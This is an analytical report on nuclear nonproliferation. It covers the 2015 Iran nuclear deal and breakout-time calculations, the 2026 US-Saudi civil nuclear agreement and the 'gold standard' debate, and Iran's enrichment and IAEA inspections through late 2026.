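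The wording of the Joint Plan of Action let both sides keep their legal positions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the final agreement would let Iran enjoy its "right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and would involve a "mutually defined enrichment programme". The text uses the word "right" for nuclear energy but describes enrichment only as a programme, whose limits Iran had to agree with others. Iran's president announced that the powers had recognised its right to enrich, but John Kerry said they had not.

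In the meantime Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent and diluted or converted its 20 percent uranium, in return for limited sanctions relief. Negotiators used the same method in the final deal of 14 July 2015, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015). They described Iran's limits as "voluntary measures", so Iran could say that it had given up nothing it was entitled to. They added that the deal set no precedent for other states or for rights under the NPT. The deal did not include the words "right to enrich", but Iran would hardly need them once the deal had run its term. The six powers would then treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state, and some of those states enrich uranium.

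### What Iran accepted in 2015

The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, and the main limits in its *Annex I* ran from that day.

| Commitment | Planned end |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all IR-1s | January 2026 |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| At most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or its equivalent | January 2031 |
| Enrichment only at Natanz, with no nuclear material at Fordow | January 2031 |
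| No reprocessing | January 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge rotors | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium concentrate from the mills | January 2041 |
| No work on designing a nuclear explosive | None |

Before sanctions relief began, Iran eliminated 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two thirds of the total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It stored the centrifuges under IAEA monitoring and did not have to destroy them.

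The original design of the heavy-water reactor at Arak could have made roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and agreed to fill the openings with concrete. The redesigned reactor would have half the power and use slightly enriched fuel. Based on the design figures in the annex, it would contain about 1.1 kilograms of plutonium after each 250-day cycle, so even running without pauses it would take about five years to make 8 kilograms. Iran also promised to send all the used fuel abroad.

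These limits would have been of little use if Iran could enrich uranium elsewhere in secret. Inspectors would therefore track uranium from the mills onward and count every centrifuge rotor, so a secret plant would need its own hidden supply of both. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to seek its ratification later.

If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to satisfy them. A commission of the eight participants (Iran, the six powers and the European Union) then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it. Five votes were enough for a decision, and the Western participants held five. The process could take up to 24 days, compared with the three and a half years inspectors had waited for access to Parchin. Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean a building. That is a fair worry about computers or explosives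 equipment, but much less so about uranium particles.

The Security Council endorsed the deal, and its earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed when the deal took effect. After that, no council resolution required Iran to stop enriching. If Iran broke its promises, any other participant could start a procedure to bring the old sanctions back, and no permanent member could veto their return.

### From two or three months to a year

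The White House estimated in April 2015 that Iran's breakout time was two to three months, and that the deal would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. A rough calculation gives similar results.

One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment. Making this from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent tails, takes about 5,360 units of separative work. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent takes only about 1,920 units, but requires 1.1 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride at that enrichment. Before the deal, Iran had about ten tonnes of low enriched hexafluoride and about 10,000 working centrifuges, which together could do about 9,000 units a year.

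The permitted 300 kilograms contain only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb needs. Iran would have to produce the rest from natural uranium. Using the stock would save about 940 units of enrichment work and leave about 4,420. Iran's centrifuges could do about 4,550 units a year, so the remaining work would take just under a year.

| Centrifuges | Low enriched uranium | Work remaining | Time needed |
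|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Plenty | 1,920 units | 2.6 months |
| 5,060 | Plenty | 1,920 units | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kilograms | 4,420 units | 6 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kilograms | 4,420 units | Just under 12 months |

The deal had to cut both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to give a year's warning. Cutting the stock lengthened breakout time slightly more, though public argument in 2015 was mostly about the number of centrifuges.

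The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges for higher enrichment, which would have slowed breakout. It also assumes that Iran would keep its stored centrifuges in storage. If Iran had expelled the inspectors and reinstalled some of those machines, it could have finished sooner, though everybody would have known what it was doing.

### Expiry dates and legitimacy

Most of the limits had end dates, which critics thought was the deal's worst fault. Iran could begin making parts for advanced centrifuges after eight years and complete machines after ten. Obama himself told a radio interviewer in April 2015 that breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero by about the thirteenth year.

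The critics could have made a stronger case, because the deal foresaw Iran moving gradually to a commercial enrichment programme. Starting from ordinary reactor fuel, a plant able to supply one reactor like Bushehr could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week. So if all parties had kept to the deal, Iran could eventually have lawfully had, under inspection, a breakout time of days.

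Supporters replied that Iran was already two or three months away, and that the monitoring of rotors and uranium would outlast the other limits. They expected fifteen years to bring better intelligence, and perhaps a different government in Tehran. This is a good argument for preferring the deal to no deal, but a weaker defense of the expiry dates, because the restrictions were to end whether or not Iran had earned any trust. For example, the European Union was to lift its remaining proliferation sanctions after eight years, even if the IAEA had not reached its broader conclusion about Iran.

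The other main criticism was that the deal rewarded defiance. Iran had hidden its programme and ignored the Security Council for nine years, yet the major powers accepted its enrichment plant. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, writes without much disapproval that Iran used the deal to normalise enrichment. Defenders pointed to the clause saying the deal set no precedent, and to limits stricter than those on any other state that enriches. But that clause cannot stop a neighbour from seeing how Iran got its plant and asking for one too.

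### A civilian purpose claimed after breaches

The NPT does not specify what happens to a state's Article IV right when the state breaks its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors recalled the inalienable right in the preamble to the same resolution that found Iran in non-compliance. A state can correct a reporting failure by submitting the missing information later.

Iran did lose the benefit of the doubt. In 2005 the Board, citing a "confidence deficit", urged it to give inspectors access to its purchasing records, some military workshops and certain staff. This went beyond what its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol required, and no rule obliged Iran to agree. Iran kept its legal freedom to enrich until the Security Council took it away, and the council restored it as part of the 2015 deal.

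Iran's purpose may also have changed. The country developed its centrifuges while it was studying how to build a bomb, and later used the same technology to make reactor-grade uranium under seal. If its leaders gave up the bomb after 2003, the civilian purpose they claimed in 2015 may have been true, even though the same claim would have been false in 2002.

In April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed documents that Israeli agents had taken from an Iranian archive on the old weapons work. The IAEA responded by repeating its 2015 conclusions, the Financial Tribune reported. On 8 May, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. He objected that it let Iran keep enriching uranium and, over time, reach the brink of a bomb, and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles. IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments,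 but Trump ordered the return of American sanctions. Relief from them had been Iran's main reason for accepting the limits.

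## 2009–2026: the "gold standard" and the US–Saudi agreement

American companies cannot sell a country a nuclear reactor, its fuel or its main parts unless the two governments have a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a "123 agreement" after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that sets its conditions. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 in force. Only two, with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Taiwan, meet the "gold standard", a term American officials began using around 2010 for a binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on the partner's territory. Many members of Congress also include the Additional Protocol in the standard. The agreement the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 requires neither that promise nor the Protocol.

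### What the law requires

The Arms Control Association (2026) lists Section 123's nine criteria in its analysis of the Saudi agreement. A non-nuclear-weapon state must keep everything it receives under permanent safeguards and accept safeguards on all its other nuclear activities. It must guard the material and never use it for a military purpose. It needs American consent to transfer, enrich or reprocess the material. If it explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its exports back.

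The consent rule covers American material and whatever the partner produces with American equipment, but not a plant that the partner builds itself and feeds with uranium from elsewhere. The gold standard covers such a plant too, because it applies to every plant on the partner's territory, whoever supplied it. But the law doesn't require the gold standard, and the president can also leave out the Additional Protocol if he gives Congress a reason.

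The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of its proliferation risks. Congress has 90 days of continuous session, not counting long recesses, to review it. An agreement that meets all nine criteria takes effect at the end of that period unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two thirds of both houses. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the criteria, Congress must vote to approve it, as it did for the agreement with India in 2008.

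Until the 1980s, Congress could block an agreement by passing a resolution in both houses, without sending it to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled this kind of veto unconstitutional.

### What the UAE promised, and what it asked for

In April 2008 the UAE announced that it would build power reactors and buy the fuel abroad. The United States wanted this policy written into the two countries' 123 agreement, which took effect in December 2009. Under the agreement, the UAE may not have an enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory or do related work there. If it does, the United States can end the cooperation and ask for its exports back.

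Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE chose a South Korean company to build four reactors. The design contained American technology, so the sale depended on the 123 agreement. All four were running by 2024 and supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The Emirati negotiators also tried to ensure that their country would not be the only one in the region to give up enrichment. An Agreed Minute attached to the agreement states that its terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives other countries in the Middle East (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2020). If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask the United States to discuss amending the agreement. However, a better Saudi deal does not release the UAE from its promise, and Congress would have to review any amendment.

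### Five countries, five outcomes

American officials soon stopped treating the UAE's terms as a general rule. In January 2012 the Obama administration told Congress that it would decide case by case whether to ask for a renunciation.

| Country | 123 agreement | Promise on enrichment and reprocessing | What happened to its reactor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | In force since 2009 | Binding renunciation | Bought four South Korean reactors |
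| Taiwan | Renewed in 2014 | Binding renunciation | Closed its last working reactor in 2025 |
| Vietnam | In force since 2014 | Statement of intent to buy fuel abroad | Cancelled its first reactors in 2016 and later revived the plan |
| Jordan | None | Refused to renounce | Chose Russian reactors in 2013 and dropped them in 2018 |
| Turkey | In force since 2008 | None | Russia is building four reactors |

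Taiwan's promise changed little in practice. The United States had already made Taiwan abandon secret weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988, and Taiwan depends on American protection.

Vietnam only stated an intention, which it could abandon without breaking the agreement. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some members of Congress were unhappy with the agreement but did not try to block it. American negotiators were stricter in the Middle East, where they insisted on a binding renunciation from Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Jordan, which has its own uranium deposits, refused, and the talks stalled. Turkey negotiated its agreement before the term "gold standard" was in use, and the agreement renews automatically, so the United States has had no easy occasion to ask for stricter terms.

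### How Saudi Arabia changed its mind

Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, once said it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing. In May 2008 it signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which affirmed its intention to rely on international fuel markets "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The memorandum, which was not binding, also acknowledged the "essential role" of the Additional Protocol. By 2019 the Saudi energy minister wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

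Saudi Arabia now presents its position as a matter of treaty rights. According to the Saudi Gazette, its representative said at the treaty's 2025 preparatory meeting, "We reject additional conditions outside the framework of the NPT". Non-aligned states make the same argument against compulsory protocols, and the Saudi version has the same weakness, because the NPT does not oblige the United States to sell nuclear technology without such conditions.

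However, Saudi leaders have said publicly when they would want a bomb. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Few governments have stated a motive for hedging so openly. But Saudi Arabia has no plant that could produce weapons material, and the Arms Control Association finds no evidence that it has broken the NPT.

American presidents of both parties negotiated with Saudi Arabia for more than ten years. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* explains that the Biden administration was interested partly because Saudi Arabia made nuclear cooperation a condition for normal relations with Israel. The talks kept failing over US demands about enrichment and the Additional Protocol until the second Trump administration dropped them.

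### The route to 20 percent

President Trump announced the 30-year agreement on 22 July 2026 and sent it to Congress on 24 August as House Document 119-191. According to the Arms Control Association's reading of the text, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a "Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study". The two-year study, which starts when the agreement takes effect, will examine whether enrichment makes commercial sense, which technologies the United States could develop at home for use in Saudi Arabia, and whether inspectors could safeguard them.

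If the two governments then build a plant with American technology, it may enrich uranium to 5 percent. After a second study, they can raise the limit to 20 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67 percent.

The text does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology, and nothing happens without its written consent. Menton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the study may only postpone the question. But she also finds it odd that the text describes enrichment in such detail, since Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and every 123 agreement already requires American consent.

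The capacity of an enrichment plant matters more than the percentage limit on its enrichment. Saudi Arabia plans two reactors of 1.4 gigawatts each, which would need roughly 280,000 units of separative work a year. Turning reactor-grade uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes fewer than 2,000 units. A plant big enough to supply the two reactors could therefore do it in less than three days, plus the time to rearrange the centrifuges.

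Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run and Saudi staff could not enter. This would follow the suppliers' 2011 guidelines, which advise against handing over the technology inside a plant. The Arms Control Association objects that information could leak during the study or through the Saudi regulator, and that the kingdom could seize the plant if relations broke down. Seizure seems the worse danger, because the kingdom could then use the centrifuges without knowing how to make them, though it would need people who could operate them.

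Two confidential side letters accompany the agreement. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a Potential US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* notes that Congress has the letters but the public does not, and that the full proliferation assessment is classified. One letter reportedly concerns a preference for American suppliers. Davenport's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years.

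If that report is correct, the study will help determine who builds a Saudi enrichment plant and when, but it can't rule one out. The ten-year wait would still be a concession, because the NPT allows Saudi Arabia to enrich now, but it would be a small one, because the country doesn't have the technology to do so.

### "There will be no enrichment"

On 23 July Trump posted, "There will be no enrichment of material!" His ambassador to the United Nations, Mike Waltz, said much the same. According to Arms Control Today, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already told Fox News in November 2025 that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, although he may have meant an earlier joint declaration.

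These statements are true only in that the agreement does not yet authorise enrichment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that the two governments would not have needed a special safeguards agreement for sensitive fuel-cycle work unless they expected such work. Wright later said, more cautiously, that there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia "in the near term".

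Trump can keep his statement true while he is president by refusing consent. But if the agreement takes effect in mid-December 2026, the two-year study will end about a month before his term does. The decision will most likely fall to his successor, who will work from the text of the agreement and will not be obliged to follow Trump's social media post.

In another post that day, Trump said the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The agreement doesn't mention the accords.

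### Inspecting only the listed sites

Instead of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepts a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. Many of its terms come from the protocol. Saudi Arabia must describe each building used for joint work, report its nuclear imports from the United States and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors can enter at the same short notice as under the protocol and take environmental samples. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the arrangement before any joint work begins.

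But all of this applies only to "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate. Uranium mines and mills that the kingdom runs alone would not be covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Undeclared sites would not be covered either. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments promise only to consult the agency on how to resolve it.

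This arrangement is weakest against secret enrichment plants, the danger that led governments to write the Additional Protocol, because a secret plant would not be a joint project with the United States. The administration's own assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA would have to demand a special inspection to see the site.

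Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since 2009. For years, an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material spared it most inspections, and it gave up the exemption only in 2024. This record shows reluctance rather than cheating, but it gives suppliers a reason to want more than the minimum safeguards.

Wright defended the omission by claiming that only two American partners had accepted the protocol. Menton writes that in fact all but two have accepted it, and the exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, inspect each other.

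### The fight in Congress

Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October 2026, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a release from Merkley's office. The Senate could vote on it from 3 December, though the vote might slip into the following week, and news reports up to 4 December gave no result. The agreement takes effect after 14 December unless both houses vote to block it and override any veto.

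Congressional aides expected a close vote in the Senate, where a simple majority is enough to pass the resolution, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Most Republicans were likely to support the president, but some had doubts, including John Kennedy of Louisiana, who called the idea that the Saudis would use the technology peacefully "an adorable thought". Aides from both parties did not expect enough votes to override a veto.

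Some of the deal's supporters had changed position. As a senator, Marco Rubio had written a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment. As secretary of state, he recommended an agreement that included neither condition. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. A year later he was assuring wavering colleagues that the safeguards were sufficient.

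Neither side's public case was very accurate. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports complaints that the deal lacks snap inspections, but the deal includes them at covered sites. Markey argued that a country with so much oil, gas and sunshine doesn't need nuclear power, but the same argument applies equally to the UAE. On the other side, Senator John Cornyn said that inspectors "would know if there were anything different going on", but that is the assurance the IAEA is least able to give without the Additional Protocol.

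Markey and Merkley promised to keep fighting the deal after Democrats take control of Congress in January. Congress could then pass a law attaching conditions to exports, as it once did for China, but Trump could veto that too.

### South Korea asks for what Japan has

South Korea has about 26 power reactors and imports all their enriched uranium, some of it from Russia. Its storage pools for used fuel are filling up. For decades it has wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, and it resents that Japan has had advance American consent to reprocess since 1988.

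In 2015 South Korea obtained a new 123 agreement, which let it enrich American uranium to below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission agreed. The United States remained opposed in practice until November 2025, when it announced support for a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association reports that the two governments are now negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme, without the transfer of American technology.

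South Korea has a much better civilian case than Saudi Arabia because it already has reactors. It also has an Additional Protocol. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and polls regularly find that around 70 percent of South Koreans want their own country to have them. In 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 percent. The IAEA's Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, and Iranian diplomats still raise the case.

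South Korea had also renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its 1992 joint declaration with North Korea. Although North Korea violated the declaration, South Korea kept to it for more than thirty years, mainly because the United States insisted.

### Does a firm line lose customers?

Supporters of renunciation argue that it saves money. Menton notes that most states have found enriched uranium cheaper to buy than to make. A country that enriches for two reactors pays more for its fuel and makes its neighbours nervous. If every new partner has to give up enrichment, none can complain that it got worse terms than the others.

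The market is less dependable than this suggests. Russia has about 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States has trouble meeting its own needs. Governments also remember that Washington stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons, but it would not fuel a large programme for long. A government that fears a long embargo therefore has a reason to want its own plant, though this does not yet apply to Saudi Arabia, which has no reactor to keep running.

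The main argument for flexibility is that strict terms drive buyers to Russia or China, which set fewer conditions, and that the United States then loses its influence over the buyers' programmes. Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the Saudis saw fixed criteria as discriminatory because other countries had avoided the same restrictions.

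There is little evidence for the commercial half of this argument. Turkey's agreement with the United States does not require it to renounce enrichment, but it bought Russian reactors because Russia offered to finance and own them. Vietnam got lenient terms but had not ordered an American reactor by the end of 2025. The Bush administration predicted American sales to India, but no American company has sold a reactor there since the 2008 agreement. The UAE accepted the strictest terms and bought from South Korea. These are only a few cases, but price and financing seem to have mattered more than the rules on enrichment.

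The worry about influence is more serious, because without an agreement the United States has no consent rights and no staff on site. But a buyer that goes to Russia or China gets reactors, and neither country has shown much interest in exporting enrichment plants. Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of the reactor. If the United States refused Saudi Arabia, it would therefore probably lose some business without bringing the kingdom closer to weapons material. Pakistan would be the exception. It has centrifuges, doesn't belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia in September 2025, though nobody has shown that it has offered to sell centrifuges.

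### When the neighbours get better terms

A government gives up little by renouncing enrichment while none of its neighbors has an enrichment plant. Once a rival gets one, the promise looks like a disadvantage the government accepted for nothing. The UAE foresaw this in 2009, and its agreement entitles it to raise the issue of looser terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis will now want a relaxation similar to Saudi Arabia's.

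The promises made so far have depended heavily on American consistency. Saudi Arabia had signed nothing binding and dropped its statement of intent. South Korea kept to its renunciation despite North Korea's cheating, but may not do so now that policy in Washington has changed. The UAE's promise is stronger than either because it is in a binding agreement and in national law, and because the country's four reactors already run on imported fuel.

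The UAE may well leave its agreement alone. But it could ask for the option to enrich even if it doesn't want an enrichment plant. It watched Iran enrich for twenty years and then came under Iranian attack in 2026, so it has reasons to ask that are unrelated to electricity. Iran can also cite the Saudi terms in its own negotiations. It has always objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face, and Trump wants it to stop enriching for 15 to 20 years, while Saudi Arabia could have American permission to start after two.

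## 2018–2026: Iran after the nuclear deal

Iran kept to the limits of the 2015 deal for a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, waiting to see whether European governments could protect its trade from American sanctions. They mostly could not, because few large companies would risk losing the American market. In May 2019 Iran announced that it would drop the limits in stages and restore them if the promised sanctions relief came back. It cited a passage in the deal saying that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

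### How Iran dropped the limits

| Date | What Iran did | Limit under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stock limit and enriched to about 4.5 percent | 300 kilograms, at 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Began accumulating uranium enriched in advanced centrifuges | Only the basic IR-1 machines |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | No nuclear material at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Stopped observing any limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 in use |
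| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors | Protocol applied, rotors monitored |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent | 3.67 percent |

None of the enrichment steps broke the NPT. Iran could also stop applying the Additional Protocol, because it had never ratified it.

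A need for fuel does not easily explain the timing of the last steps. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent a few days after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led the old weapons work, was assassinated in November 2020. Iran announced enrichment to 60 percent two days after an explosion at Natanz in April 2021. It blamed Israel for both attacks. Iran was using higher enrichment to retaliate and gain bargaining power, and it could do so because each step was lawful under the treaty and brought it closer to a bomb.

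Inspectors' loss of access in February 2021 probably did more lasting damage than any single enrichment step. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), inspectors have not since seen the workshops that make and test centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. In February 2021 Iran also stopped giving early notice of new plants. The IAEA considers that notice a legal obligation, and says Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not provide it.

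President Biden's government negotiated with Iran in 2021 and 2022 over restoring the deal, but the talks failed.

### 440.9 kilograms

Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew slowly at first and then very fast. It was about 182 kilograms in October 2024, and the IAEA estimates that it had reached 440.9 kilograms by 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that.

About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains one significant quantity, so by the IAEA's measure Iran's stock could yield about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

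Making one bomb's worth of 90 percent uranium from this stock would take only about 60 units of separative work if the plant left its tails at 20 percent, compared with about 1,920 units starting from uranium at 3.67 percent. Seven hundred of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do the 60 units in about five weeks, so a government with this stock would not need a plant the size of Natanz. Stopping at 20 percent tails wastes some material, so the whole stock would yield nine bombs instead of ten.

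Iran said it wanted the 60 percent uranium for "targets", small pieces of uranium that operators irradiate in a reactor to make medical isotopes. This is a real use, but it needs very little material, and most producers elsewhere have switched to low enriched uranium. Iran turned about 2 kilograms into targets in 2022. In June 2026 the IAEA noted that the Tehran facility that separates the isotopes was not processing any uranium targets. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr uses fuel enriched to 5 percent or less, and its Tehran research reactor uses fuel enriched to 20 percent.

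The United States told the 2026 Review Conference that Iran had enriched uranium to levels "with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That description is fair for a stockpile of 440 kilograms, though it would be slightly too strong for a few kilograms. Under the Foster criteria of 1968, such a surplus is evidence about purpose, and it points more clearly to hedging than to a decision to build a bomb. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme it suspended in 2003.

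### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, not its uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it had declared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Western officials suspect the traces come from Iran's weapons programme before 2003. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

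Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet two days later.

Israel said it was acting to stop Iran from getting a bomb. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, but the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan.

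The strikes therefore removed the larger, slower part of Iran's capability but left the enriched uranium, which represents most of the enrichment work Iran had already done. They also ended inspections at the bombed plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

### Sanctions return

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the 2015 deal's veto-proof procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions on Iran, a few weeks before their power to use it expired. The sanctions returned a month later, along with the resolutions of 2006 to 2010, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing. Iran, Russia and China call the procedure invalid, partly because they say the Europeans had not kept their promises under the deal.

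If the resolutions are in force, the Security Council has barred Iran from enriching uranium, as it did in 2006, so whether Article IV includes a right to enrich makes little difference to what Iran may do now. Without Russian and Chinese cooperation, however, the sanctions are easier to evade than they were the first time.

On 9 September, while the procedure was running, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's envoy blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the state of inspections.

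### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, attended and advised on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time in a much larger war. Strikes that day killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, elected Mojtaba Khamenei to replace him (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026).

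Nuclear sites were a smaller part of this war than of the first, because the important ones were already in ruins. The IAEA saw from satellite images that attacks had damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and severely damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Attacks also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the power reactor at Bushehr. Bushehr is the part of Iran's programme that matters least for a bomb, and it was the only place inspectors could still visit.

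A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest fighting. On 17 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran would have diluted the uranium in Iran, under IAEA supervision, as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, before any of that had happened. Their dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route at the mouth of the Gulf, rather than over uranium.

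### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board repeatedly put this off for more than a year. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the Board was giving Iran time to cooperate, but that Iran cooperated less during that time. The Board finally reported Iran on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against. The report will probably have little practical effect, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions and the old ones had already returned.

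Grossi reported on 13 November that Iran has let inspectors into only one of its declared nuclear facilities, Bushehr. Before June 2025 they had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors cannot verify the condition or whereabouts of the 440.9 kilograms, or of another 8,600 kilograms of uranium at lower enrichment. The agency is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which is not a finding that Iran has diverted material.

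The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the tunnel network that held the highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The vehicles might have been there to repair the site or move the uranium, and only an inspection could show which.

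Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it. It also suspects that inspectors' findings help its enemies, since attacks have followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. In November the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran replied that the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information, but he maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

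Grossi has the better legal position. Iran owes its safeguards obligations to the IAEA and the other parties to the NPT, almost none of which attacked it. A state may leave the treaty, but it has no right to stop complying while it remains a party. Iran's practical complaint is much harder to answer, because any government that learns what Iran tells inspectors about the location of its uranium could use the information to choose targets, and Grossi can't promise that nobody will bomb the location. He has suggested gradual steps instead of a full return. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

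### The sentence that sank the Review Conference

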